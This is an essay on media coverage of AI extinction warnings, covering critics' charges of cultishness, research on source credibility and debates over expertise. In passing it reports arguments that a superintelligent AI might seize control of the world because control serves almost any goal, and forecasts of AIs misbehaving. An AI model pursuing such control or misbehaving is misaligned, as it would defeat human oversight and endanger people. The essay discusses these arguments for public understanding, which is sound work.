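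Stuart Russell has the clearest claim to independence from Yudkowsky and MIRI. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, has a section called "What if we do succeed?" about what would follow if AI research reached its goal. Yudkowsky was a teenager at the time, and MIRI was founded five years later. Russell has since read MIRI's work, and the institute lists him as an adviser, so it may have influenced his present views.

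When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He said he changed his mind because thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging the numbers that make up the model, whereas people have to teach one another slowly through language. That reason came from his own research. But he also argued that such an AI might seize control because control helps with almost any goal, and Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had made that argument years earlier. Hinton had met Bostrom by 2015, when the New Yorker described a conversation between them.

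Yoshua Bengio has said that he had known the arguments about AI risk for years, partly from Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, but didn't take them seriously enough until he saw from ChatGPT how fast the technology was moving. He is an expert judge of that speed, but his views on the risk aren't wholly independent of Russell's.

A reader might reasonably count the three men as two independent endorsers and MIRI as a third. If each endorser doubles the odds, that would raise the probability from 10 per cent to 47, before counting any sceptics. The figure is only as reliable as those assumptions, and it applies to the claim that AI is a serious danger, not that it will almost certainly kill everyone.

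Disagreement is also a sign that people have thought for themselves, since disciples would probably have kept more of the doctrine. Collier writes that most researchers who fear extinction have important disagreements with MIRI and are much less convinced that a single AI will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity. Even *AI 2027* forecasts several competing AIs that grow more capable over some years, which would give people chances to catch them misbehaving.

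### Strange company

Andreessen's essay also calls AI risk a cult. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. He adds that California is famous for its cults and that some end in violence. He lists airstrikes on data centres and "nuclear war" among the cult's demands, which exaggerates the TIME op-ed much as VICE did. He admits that the cult has drawn in some real industry experts and that some believers helped to invent the technology.

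Andreessen acknowledges that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". So he also argues on the merits that AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing, and therefore has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only a machine that reliably steers towards some outcome. A chess program isn't alive either, and it still beats people who are trying hard to stop it. Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what observation would prove the believers wrong.

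The comparison with religion predates the current AI boom. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who has no earned degree, said in the New Yorker in 2015 that the dispute over superintelligence was about religion, not technology, and that people were turning to metaphysics to cope with being human. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a video conversation with Becker about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the political scientist David Karpf jokes that rationalism is to Silicon Valley as Scientology is to Hollywood. Karpf notes that Becker didn't find this funny, because he thought it was true.

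An essay from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, likens the AI apocalypse to earlier prophesied ones and states the conclusion that such comparisons usually only suggest: that policymakers can worry less about the warnings, which mainly reveal very old fears. Logicians call this the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. For example, people have feared plagues for religious reasons for thousands of years, but plagues are still a real danger.

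The comparison to religion also fits both sides. *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Henry Farrell's essay for The Economist, likens the quarrel between doomers and "e/acc", the accelerationists who want AI as fast as possible, to a religious schism. If resembling a religion made a belief false, both sides would be wrong about what superintelligence will do, and policymakers would still have to find out what it will do.

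Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the label TESCREAL in 2023, make a more scholarly version of the argument. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that protecting the far future should be a top priority. In their 2024 paper, they argue that the ideals behind the pursuit of AGI have roots in the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say that discriminatory attitudes from that movement remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

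*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, examines what drives people to try to build AGI. The history of their ideas is a sensible place to look, and using it to explain their motives is not a fallacy. Readers go wrong when they use that history to decide whether AGI would be dangerous. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, traces AI boosters and doomers to the same bundle of ideologies. If people with the same intellectual ancestry disagree about whether to build AGI, that ancestry can't show who is right. Gebru and Torres themselves want researchers to work on defined tasks that can have safety protocols and, like Yudkowsky, want them to stop trying to build an all-knowing system.

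In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Becker set out to explain in scientific detail why the ideas of Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil don't work. In an interview reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, he recalls that many people dismissed the two men "out of hand", but that he couldn't find such an explanation. In Tech Policy Press' *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, the interviewer said the book targets the curious origins of these ideas as well as their scientific flaws, and Becker agreed.

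One of Becker's objections in *More Everything Forever* is to the way longtermists calculate. If 10^52 people might exist in the future and a research project has one chance in 10^40 of saving them, the expected number of lives saved is a trillion, so the project appears to be worth more than saving a billion people today. Becker points out that this result depends completely on the tiny probability, for which there is very little evidence. This is a strong objection to that kind of calculation, but it doesn't apply to Yudkowsky and Soares. They think disaster is extremely likely, and their case needs only the eight billion people alive now.

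The most serious charges against the rationalist community concern misconduct. In the personal essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, the programmer Ian Duncan (2026) argues that people need to understand this subculture before they can judge how serious Coxon's warning is. Duncan says that former participants describe some of the community's psychological workshops as coercive.

If the workshop allegations are true, they matter to anyone thinking of attending, and arguably to a government deciding whether people from this community should run its AI safety institute. They could also support the copying argument, because people under pressure to conform may not have reached their views independently. But they don't bear on whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

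Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, from September 2026, handles affiliation better than most coverage. Its writer admits to lacking the qualifications to judge AI dangers, finds the popular versions of these movements absurd, and says the number of doomers in them "gives me a lot of pause". But the writer adds that the movements' absurdity doesn't show that "AI is fine". Arc's reviewer similarly rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's hopes of re-engineering humanity but thinks dismissing the two writers would be a mistake.

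### How "doomer" became an insult in Washington

When Bloomberg called Yudkowsky an "AI Doomer" in March 2023, the word at least described his forecast. Three months later, Andreessen published an essay that also treated people who worry about hate speech and people who expect automation to destroy jobs as kinds of doomer. He had politicians in mind. He wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin's (2023) Fortune article, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote*.

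The week after President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* granted that the doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith but said that others were exploiting them. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, was blunter, calling the threat nonsense and AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. Listing only failed alarms would guarantee that result, but one of its examples is a 2019 forecast about the next pandemic, which arrived within months.

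Some writers objected to the word "doomer". Yglesias (2024) pointed out in *What the AI debate is really about* that few people who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, and that nobody calls supporters of utility regulation "electricity doomers". Others used the word without contempt. In the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) described the industry's apocalyptic voices as more panicked "and harder to dismiss". By September 2026 the word was ordinary enough for a business headline, and Lichtenberg (2026) applied it to Coxon's post in Fortune's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

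That month the Trump administration began using the label as a political attack. Three years earlier the word had described a pessimistic forecast, but now it came close to an accusation of disloyalty. Coxon's post had spread widely, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves warning about the technology. Scribner reports that Donald Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a hoax", and that his adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with links to effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. In the Semafor article *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

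The affiliation was often loose. Scribner notes that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to effective altruism, but that neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. This line of attack can also be used against people with credentials. Two Oxford philosophers started the movement, and Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026) observe in the Fortune article *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that its highly educated membership makes it easy to caricature as elitist. Critics can thus object to the effective altruists' education as well as to Yudkowsky's limited schooling.

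Effective altruism's political opponents don't agree on what is wrong with it either. The administration was accusing the movement of holding Silicon Valley back, but a month after the Pentagon's post, Gyauch-Lewis argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026) that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified hoarding wealth.

### The critics' own affiliations

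People who dismiss a warning because of who is behind it usually have affiliations too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI, and Barnett and colleagues were defending their own business. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the September campaign against people who warn about AI. Johnston founded an AI watchdog, the Midas Project, so he isn't neutral either, but he concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings and deserve scepticism.

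None of this refutes the critics. Whether machines will have goals or kill people doesn't depend on Andreessen's investments or MIRI's donors. A reporter who mentions one side's interests should mention the other's, and should also ask someone about the arguments themselves.

Nolan and Forlini write that attacks on effective altruism have become a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They cite a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Most of those people presumably heard about the danger from the news and haven't examined the arguments, so their answers are almost no evidence that the danger is real. But the poll shows that the worry has spread far beyond effective altruism, so a politician who discredits the movement will still have to answer most of the public.

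## What a messenger's standing does to readers

Arguments about how journalists should describe Yudkowsky assume that the description changes what readers believe. Psychologists have tested this assumption on other topics since the mid-twentieth century by giving people the same text attributed to different sources. Much less research exists on AI warnings. A campaign group has measured how far particular articles and videos change people's minds, and Soares has done the same for one of his own talks, but neither isolated the effect of the speaker's standing.

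### The same text under different names

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale history students short articles on four current topics, such as whether a practical atomic submarine could be built yet. Some students read an article attributed at the end to a source most of them trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others read the same article attributed to a source they distrusted, such as the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Five days earlier, the students had given their opinions in a survey they thought was unrelated.

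Right after the students read an article, their opinions had shifted towards it in a net 23.0 per cent of cases when it carried a trusted name and 6.6 per cent when it carried a distrusted one. They learned almost as much under either kind of name, answering 84.0 per cent of the factual questions correctly with a trusted name and 81.5 per cent with a distrusted one. They understood the article under Pravda's name but didn't accept it. Four weeks later, the shifts were about 12 per cent for trusted names and 14 per cent for distrusted ones, so the trusted names had lost their advantage.

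The main analysis covers only 61 students, and the results varied by topic. The article on submarines shifted opinion by a net 36 percentage points when attributed to Oppenheimer and not at all when attributed to Pravda, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. Americans in 1951 also distrusted Pravda more for its motives than for a lack of expertise on submarines, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of credentials themselves.

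*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 data sets from experiments of this kind, with 4,502 participants. Just after the message, people who had seen a credible name were more persuaded than the other group by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. The typical person who had seen a credible name was therefore more persuaded than about 66 per cent of the other group, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. About two weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 0.23 standard deviations, or 59 per cent.

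The name mattered most to people who had no opinion on the subject yet and no deep knowledge of it, for whom the gap was 0.75 at first and 0.35 later. Among people who knew a lot and already had an opinion, it fell from 0.24 to 0.16. Most Americans probably had no opinion on extinction by AI when TIME published Yudkowsky's op-ed. According to *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, the share of survey participants who named AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose from 12 per cent in April 2023 to 24 per cent in a later survey. An author's label should matter less as more people form an opinion.

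The effect also depends on people remembering who the source was. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, one of those that Kumkale and colleagues include, a gap of 0.35 had shrunk to 0.02 after three weeks, but it was 0.75 when the experimenters reminded people of the source. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, studied messages from distrusted sources that grow more persuasive with time, and found a stronger increase when people learned about the source only after the message. For people who learn about the source afterwards, *The continued influence effect and situation models* uses a delay of just 45 minutes, assuming that the source's influence will be gone by then.

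Reporters usually describe a source before quoting him, and they do so again in each new story. The effect of a dismissive phrase in one article will probably fade, but if every outlet repeats the phrase, it may work like the reminder in Kelman and Hovland's experiment, in which reminding listeners who the speaker was restored the effect of his credibility on their opinions.

These figures probably overstate how much a few words in a news story can do. Kumkale and colleagues left out experiments whose participants hadn't noticed that one source was less credible, whereas a newspaper reader may skim past a descriptor. Most of the experiments also compare a credible source with a less credible one. Hovland and Weiss pointed out that without a neutral version, nobody can tell whether the credible source adds persuasion or the other reduces it. Yudkowsky's lack of a degree might make readers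 believe him less than an author with no description, or he might only miss the extra trust they give professors.

### Doctors and ordinary users

Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing*, come closer to the question of credentials by comparing experts with ordinary users. From 16 comparisons of health claims on social media, they estimate that experts have an advantage of 0.20 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.009 to 0.387). The average advantage could thus be close to zero, and the results vary between experiments far more than chance would explain.

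In one experiment, Kareklas and colleagues showed 272 Americans online comments about vaccination attributed to either a medical doctor or a student of English literature, and participants found the doctor more credible. But when Heiss and colleagues showed 956 Americans TikTok videos about depression and suicide, viewers found a speaker who identified as a clinical psychologist less credible than one who claimed no qualification. The psychologist also wore smarter clothes, and the other speaker appeared in a bedroom, so the label may not have caused the difference.

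An expert label may backfire when other signals clash with it. Lee and Sundar found that a doctor's tweets about weight loss were more persuasive than an ordinary user's if the account had many followers, and less persuasive if it had few. Their study had only 63 participants, though, and two of the four papers that looked for such a clash found none. If the effect is real, calling somebody an "AI expert" and then describing his golden top hat could do him more harm than using a plainer label.

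Profiles and reviews also affect whether readers like a person. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* reports an experiment in which likeable experts with high-quality evidence got an average persuasiveness rating of 84.5, and dislikeable ones 72.8. With low-quality evidence, the ratings were 62.7 and 47.9. Being likeable raised the rating by 12 to 15 points, less than high-quality evidence did. The Washington Post's reviewer may therefore have weakened Yudkowsky and Soares's case by comparing them to "aggrieved patriarchs", even though she accepted that they are experts.

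### Surveys of AI warnings

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, has measured the effect of real news items. Otto Barten's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes its first survey, which Alexia Georgiadis ran in December 2022 with 500 American and Dutch participants in ten groups of 50. Participants ranked events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Each group then read or watched a different item and answered again. Georgiadis counted a person's awareness as raised if AI entered their ranking or moved up it.

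Awareness rose in 26 to 64 per cent of participants, depending on the item, and the average estimate of the risk rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Participants said they would prefer to learn more from scholarly articles, but videos influenced them more than written news did.

A CNN video called "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race" did especially well. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Barten's post, thought this might be because of Stephen Hawking's reputation as a genius. Jakub Kraus replied that most of the video, from 1:20 to the end at 5:51, is an interview with James Barrat, an author and documentary filmmaker. A CNBC article that was mostly about Hawking had unremarkable results. Kraus thought the video did well because Barrat is an excellent speaker.

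The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans in seven groups of 50. This time the CNN item was an interview with Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It raised awareness in 48 per cent of viewers, clearly fewer than the earlier CNN video featuring Barrat, a filmmaker. But Barrat's headline included Hawking's name, and by April more people listed AI before watching anything, which left less room for an increase.

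Yudkowsky's op-ed also raised awareness in 48 per cent of its readers, as did a CNBC item with Gary Marcus, then introduced as a New York University professor. An Economist item raised awareness in 52 per cent, and two Fox News items in about 30 per cent each. The gaps between the items were different on the Observatory's other measures.

| Item, April 2023 | Rise in mean estimate of extinction risk (points) | Rise in concern (scale of 0 to 10) | Participants with some trust in the outlet |
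|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, Yudkowsky's op-ed | 11 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| CNN, Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus | 9 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | About 8 | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| Fox News, video on the White House's response | About 8 | 0.7 | 62% |
| TIME, Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | About 4 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| Fox News, article on Geoffrey Hinton | About 4 | 0.9 | 55% |

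On the first measure, credentials almost seem to hurt. The man without a degree ranks first, while Hinton ties for last with Yampolskiy, a computer scientist with a doctorate. Barten, who wrote up the surveys, was Yampolskiy's co-author, so the Observatory's results did not favor its own side. On the second measure, the two TIME articles tie.

The items differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute these results to the authors' standing. Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die, and a more frightening text may produce a higher number whoever wrote it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, found that fear and the credibility of the message were key to raising people's perception of the risk. The Observatory also found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more.

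The outlet alone can influence readers. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* describes an experiment in which Heinbach and colleagues gave German readers an invented article about superfoods. The article changed readers' attitudes more when it seemed to come from the website of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected newspaper, than from that of the tabloid Bild. Hinton's low score may therefore reflect what participants thought of Fox. Comparing the two TIME articles avoids this problem, but they still differ in text and length.

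Readers of the op-ed may not have known that Yudkowsky lacks a degree, since TIME's author note didn't mention it. If participants read the note, the survey measured their response to an author with a flattering introduction.

The ranking also changes with the question. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, support for a six-month pause was highest after the Russell and Marcus items, at 54 per cent. But both men were arguing for that pause, while Yudkowsky had written that six months was too little.

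Groups of 50 are also too small for fine comparisons. If awareness rose in 48 per cent of 50 people, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 34 to 62 per cent, so the Economist's four-point lead could easily be chance. Even the 18-point gap between the op-ed and either Fox item has an interval from about minus 1 to 37. A few readers can also shift the average considerably. If five people in a group of 50 jump from 10 per cent to 90, the mean rises by eight points, which is more than the difference between the two TIME articles.

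No group read something unrelated to AI, so some people may have raised their answers because they could guess what the survey was about. Peter Wildeford warned in a comment that people on Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and educated. These problems weaken any estimate of how much the items would change the general public's views. They matter less for comparing the items with each other, since they affect every group.

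### Soares at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on a talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about the 2025 book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

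Participants' median estimate that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That rise overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares represent by their midpoints, and the median moved up by one range from "40–60%". The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and the rest, 61 per cent of the group, didn't change it.

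Newcomers changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and two lowered theirs. In the psychologists' experiments, a speaker's standing also affects newcomers most, so it may explain the change. But these newcomers were hearing the arguments almost for the first time, which could explain it equally well.

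The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93 per cent already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and didn't follow up with attendees later. They were also evaluating their own event, where Soares spoke and Kestin moderated. Soares, who has no doctorate, evidently can persuade newcomers in a sympathetic room, but the event carried Harvard's name, and no other audience heard a professor give the same talk.

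### An experiment that would isolate credentials

A better experiment would give every reader the same article and change only the line that introduces its author. It could start with three versions: one that calls the author a professor of computer science, one that says the author has no degree, and one that doesn't describe the author. The third version would show whether a professorship makes readers believe the article more or the lack of a degree makes them believe it less. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers could use a text that a professor and a person without a degree had both agreed to sign. Later rounds could test labels the press uses, such as "decision theorist", "AI expert" and "doomer".

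Participants should estimate the risk several days before reading the article, among unrelated questions, as Hovland and Weiss's students did. After reading, they should estimate it again, say which policies they support, and recall how the article described its author. The researchers should keep participants who don't remember the description in the analysis, because real readers skim too.

The experiment would need many more people than the Observatory's surveys had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs about 15.7/d² people in each group. Simmonds and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.20, which would require about 390 people per group. With only 50 per group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of 0.56 or more, which is larger than the average effect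 Kumkale and colleagues found even straight after the message.

The researchers should also repeat the questions two weeks later, when the effect will probably be smaller. If it shrinks in the same proportion as in Kumkale and colleagues' review, from 0.20 to about 0.11, each group needs about 1,300 people. Accounting for participants' answers from before the experiment reduces this number, because those answers explain much of the variation between people. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, about 660 people per group are enough. With three groups, and three in ten participants dropping out, the experiment would need to start with about 2,800 people, eight times as many as the April 2023 survey. In the follow-up, participants should answer once without seeing the description of the author and once after being reminded of it, to show whether a label's faded effect returns when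 a new article repeats the label.

This would still measure only people who read the whole article because somebody asked them to, a limit Hovland and Weiss acknowledged in their own "captive audience". Outside an experiment, a description can also affect whether an editor prints the article and whether anyone opens it. Researchers could test the effect on readers by showing people headlines with different descriptors and counting clicks. To test the effect on editors, they would have to send them the same op-ed with different biographies, and the editors might object.

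## Arguments over whether credentials should decide who is an expert

Trusting a warning more because a professor gives it makes sense only if professors are more likely to be right. The same question comes up outside AI. On Joe Rogan's podcast in April 2025, the commentator Douglas Murray complained that Rogan kept inviting "people who have appointed themselves experts who are not experts". The comedian Dave Smith, the other guest, called this anti-democratic. He said that outsiders like him had been right about school closures in the pandemic, and asked whether Murray was an expert himself. The Norwegian science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, uses the quarrel to introduce a problem that reporters face every day. Murray wanted Rogan to check qualifications, while Smith wanted people to look at who had been right. Scholars have better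 arguments for both positions, and for others.

### Credentials as a gate

Jon Kåre Time says that journalists often lack the competence to judge what experts tell them. He gives the example of a reporter working alone on a Sunday who has to write about new dietary guidelines and will probably call somebody already known for having opinions on food. The case for requiring credentials is that reporters who can't assess an argument need another way to choose whom to quote, and a degree is quick to check and hard to fake. Requiring one also protects reporters from the many people with alarming theories, most of them wrong, whom they could never investigate individually.

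The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, explains how a degree can be good evidence even for somebody who knows nothing about the subject. He imagines a novice listening to two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice has five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- appraisals by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
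- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, and he uses them to explain why credentials have any value. An astronomer can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130. Ordinary people can't work that out, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can look up and check. People who keep getting such predictions right must know something that others don't, and if they train students, it is reasonable to infer that the students have similar knowledge. A doctorate in astronomy is trustworthy because it connects its holder to successes that outsiders could see.

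This also shows when a credential is weak. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who doubted that mental health professionals had much expertise, even though their profession values credentials highly. Machine learning researchers have built many successful programs that anyone can use, which shows that they can make AI work. Those successes are much weaker evidence that they can predict what a superintelligence would do, because no such prediction has been tested yet.

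A credential is also partly a sign that its holder agrees with the field. Goldman assumes that authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those authorities consider fundamental. If a whole field shares a mistake, its graduates will probably share it, and requiring credentials will exclude the people most likely to point it out.

Courts decide who may testify as an expert. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges should bar witnesses who are recognisably speaking outside their competence, even if those witnesses say they are not speaking as experts. Under this strict proposal, judges would still consider track records as well as credentials. Newspapers also don't have to reach a verdict as juries do, and can report that a question is open.

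The proposal builds on the work of the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), he uses the term "trespassers" for people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such doses and found that they didn't have the effects he claimed.

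Ballantyne gives two reasons why trespassers go wrong without noticing. One is that people who know little about a subject also lack the knowledge to recognise their mistakes. The other is that skills often fail to carry over from one field to another, or carry over when they shouldn't. Experimenters told middle school students that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. About three quarters of the students gave a number. One who answered 36 explained that this was the kind of thing you do in such problems.

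An editor could reasonably use this against Yudkowsky, who is extremely confident and never had a teacher in the subject who could tell him he was wrong. Ballantyne's essay is only about scholars, but *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, also applies the idea to untrained novices.

Still, Ballantyne doesn't argue that experts must have credentials. He defines expertise as having enough relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and he distinguishes this from credentials and social standing, so a person could meet his definition without a degree. And Pauling, his main example of a trespasser, had some of the best credentials in the world.

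### Judging the argument itself

Yudkowsky has an obvious interest in opposing a credential requirement, and he wrote one of the clearest arguments against relying on authority, the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In it, a famous geologist and a 14-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else should believe the geologist. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out, Yudkowsky says the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

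His reason has to do with how experts come to believe things. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it. Experts examine those arguments and are persuaded. Somebody who knows only that an expert believes the claim can infer that good arguments probably exist, but somebody who has examined the arguments doesn't need the inference. Let H be the claim, A the full assessment of the argument for it, and E an expert's endorsement. Then

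P(H | A, E) = P(H | A)

The argument "screens off" the authority, meaning that once a reader has fully assessed the argument, learning about the authority's endorsement doesn't change the probability that the claim is true.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a garden sprinkler. It runs for 10 per cent of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 per cent chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. If they learn that the sprinkler is on, they should raise it to 90 per cent, and the fact that it is night no longer matters, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

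If it doesn't matter who makes or endorses an argument once a reader has fully assessed it, then readers who have done so for the 2025 book can ignore the fact that Yudkowsky left school after eighth grade. They can also ignore Geoffrey Hinton's agreement that AI is dangerous and every endorsement on the book's website.

Yudkowsky admits that nobody can do without authority completely, because a better authority is more likely to know about opposing evidence and because some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He says people should trust a statement about probability more if it comes from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority on the subject, than if it comes from him. He calls this advantage slight, but for most readers it would be large.

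Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50 per cent likely to be true. He finds arguments sound in 60 per cent of cases where the conclusion is true, and in 40 per cent of cases where it is false. When he finds the argument for this claim sound, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:2, so he should now think the claim 60 per cent likely. Then he learns that an independent endorser, who is right 80 per cent of the time, accepts the claim. This multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, bringing them to 6:1, a probability of about 86 per cent. The endorsement raised his estimate by 26 points, compared with 10 from his own reading.

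Yudkowsky's equation is still correct, but this reader can't use it because it requires a full assessment of the argument. He has only his own verdict, which is wrong 40 per cent of the time. The table shows the results for better readers and for cases where the endorser rejects the claim.

| How often the reader judges arguments correctly | Probability after finding the argument sound | If the endorser also accepts the claim | If the endorser rejects it |
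|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 86% | 27% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for a reader who finishes the book convinced. If he is only fairly good at judging such arguments and a reliable specialist rejects this one, he should conclude that he has probably missed something. He can ignore the specialist only if he judges such arguments perfectly, as in the last row.

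These results depend on the endorser being right 80 per cent of the time, and on the two people making different mistakes. If the same flawed but persuasive argument would fool both of them, the endorsement is weaker evidence. If the endorser is right only 55 per cent of the time, the endorsement moves the weak reader from 60 to about 65 per cent. Nobody has measured how often a professor of computer science is right about human extinction, so a reporter can't assume the figure is near 80.

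Goldman describes a way to compare experts without judging the whole argument or simply trusting credentials. Even a listener who can't tell whether the experts' technical claims are true can notice that one of them answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. That is evidence that the first knows more, though not strong evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. A reporter can get this evidence with a few phone calls, by taking a critic's best objection to Yudkowsky and then taking his answer back to the critic. This would have been a useful way to cover the objection that the book assumes a sudden jump in AI's abilities, an assumption Yudkowsky says his argument doesn't need.

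### Experience without certificates

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and government scientists had to decide what to do about the sheep. The local farmers knew how sheep graze on those hills and how rainwater moves across them. They had also kept sheep near the Sellafield nuclear plant for decades, so they had experience with animals grazing on mildly radioactive grass. The scientists were reluctant to take their advice.

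The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use this case, which their colleague Brian Wynne had studied, to argue that expertise is real but doesn't always come with a certificate. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) distinguishes two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise know enough to contribute to a field's work, while people with interactional expertise know enough to discuss that work well with those who do it. The farmers had contributory expertise, in some respects more than the scientists had.

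Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert. They say the farmers were experts whom no institution had certified. Such experts belong to small groups with specialised experience, so Collins and Evans don't conclude that everyone's opinion is equally good.

Collins and Evans argue that scientists have no more authority than other citizens on technical questions outside their own specialism. They add that scientists who watch a dispute from outside are often more certain about it than those involved, because they hear a simplified version. On this view, a computer science professor who works on databases is not an expert on AI risk, even if a headline calls her one.

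By this standard, Yudkowsky probably has contributory expertise in the theory of alignment, since academics still build on *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper he co-wrote. He has interactional expertise at most in training large models, where he has no comparable record. Connor Leahy, who has built language models, has a better claim to contributory expertise in that subject. Interactional expertise is still useful. US AIDS activists had to learn the language of science before they could represent patients in discussions of clinical trials. Reporters who cover AI also need some interactional expertise to notice when a source is bluffing.

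A review in American Scientist calls interactional expertise promising but complains that it doesn't tell jurors, officials or patients which fields are relevant, which experts to trust, or how much of it they need. Collins and Evans accept part of this criticism. They say long experience of drawing up astrological charts shouldn't count in technical decisions, but admit they have almost nothing to say about how to separate such fields from legitimate ones. They tentatively suggest asking whether a group's knowledge is continuous with that of accepted specialists. This test would include the sheep farmers, whose knowledge was continuous with the radiation scientists', but not astrologers.

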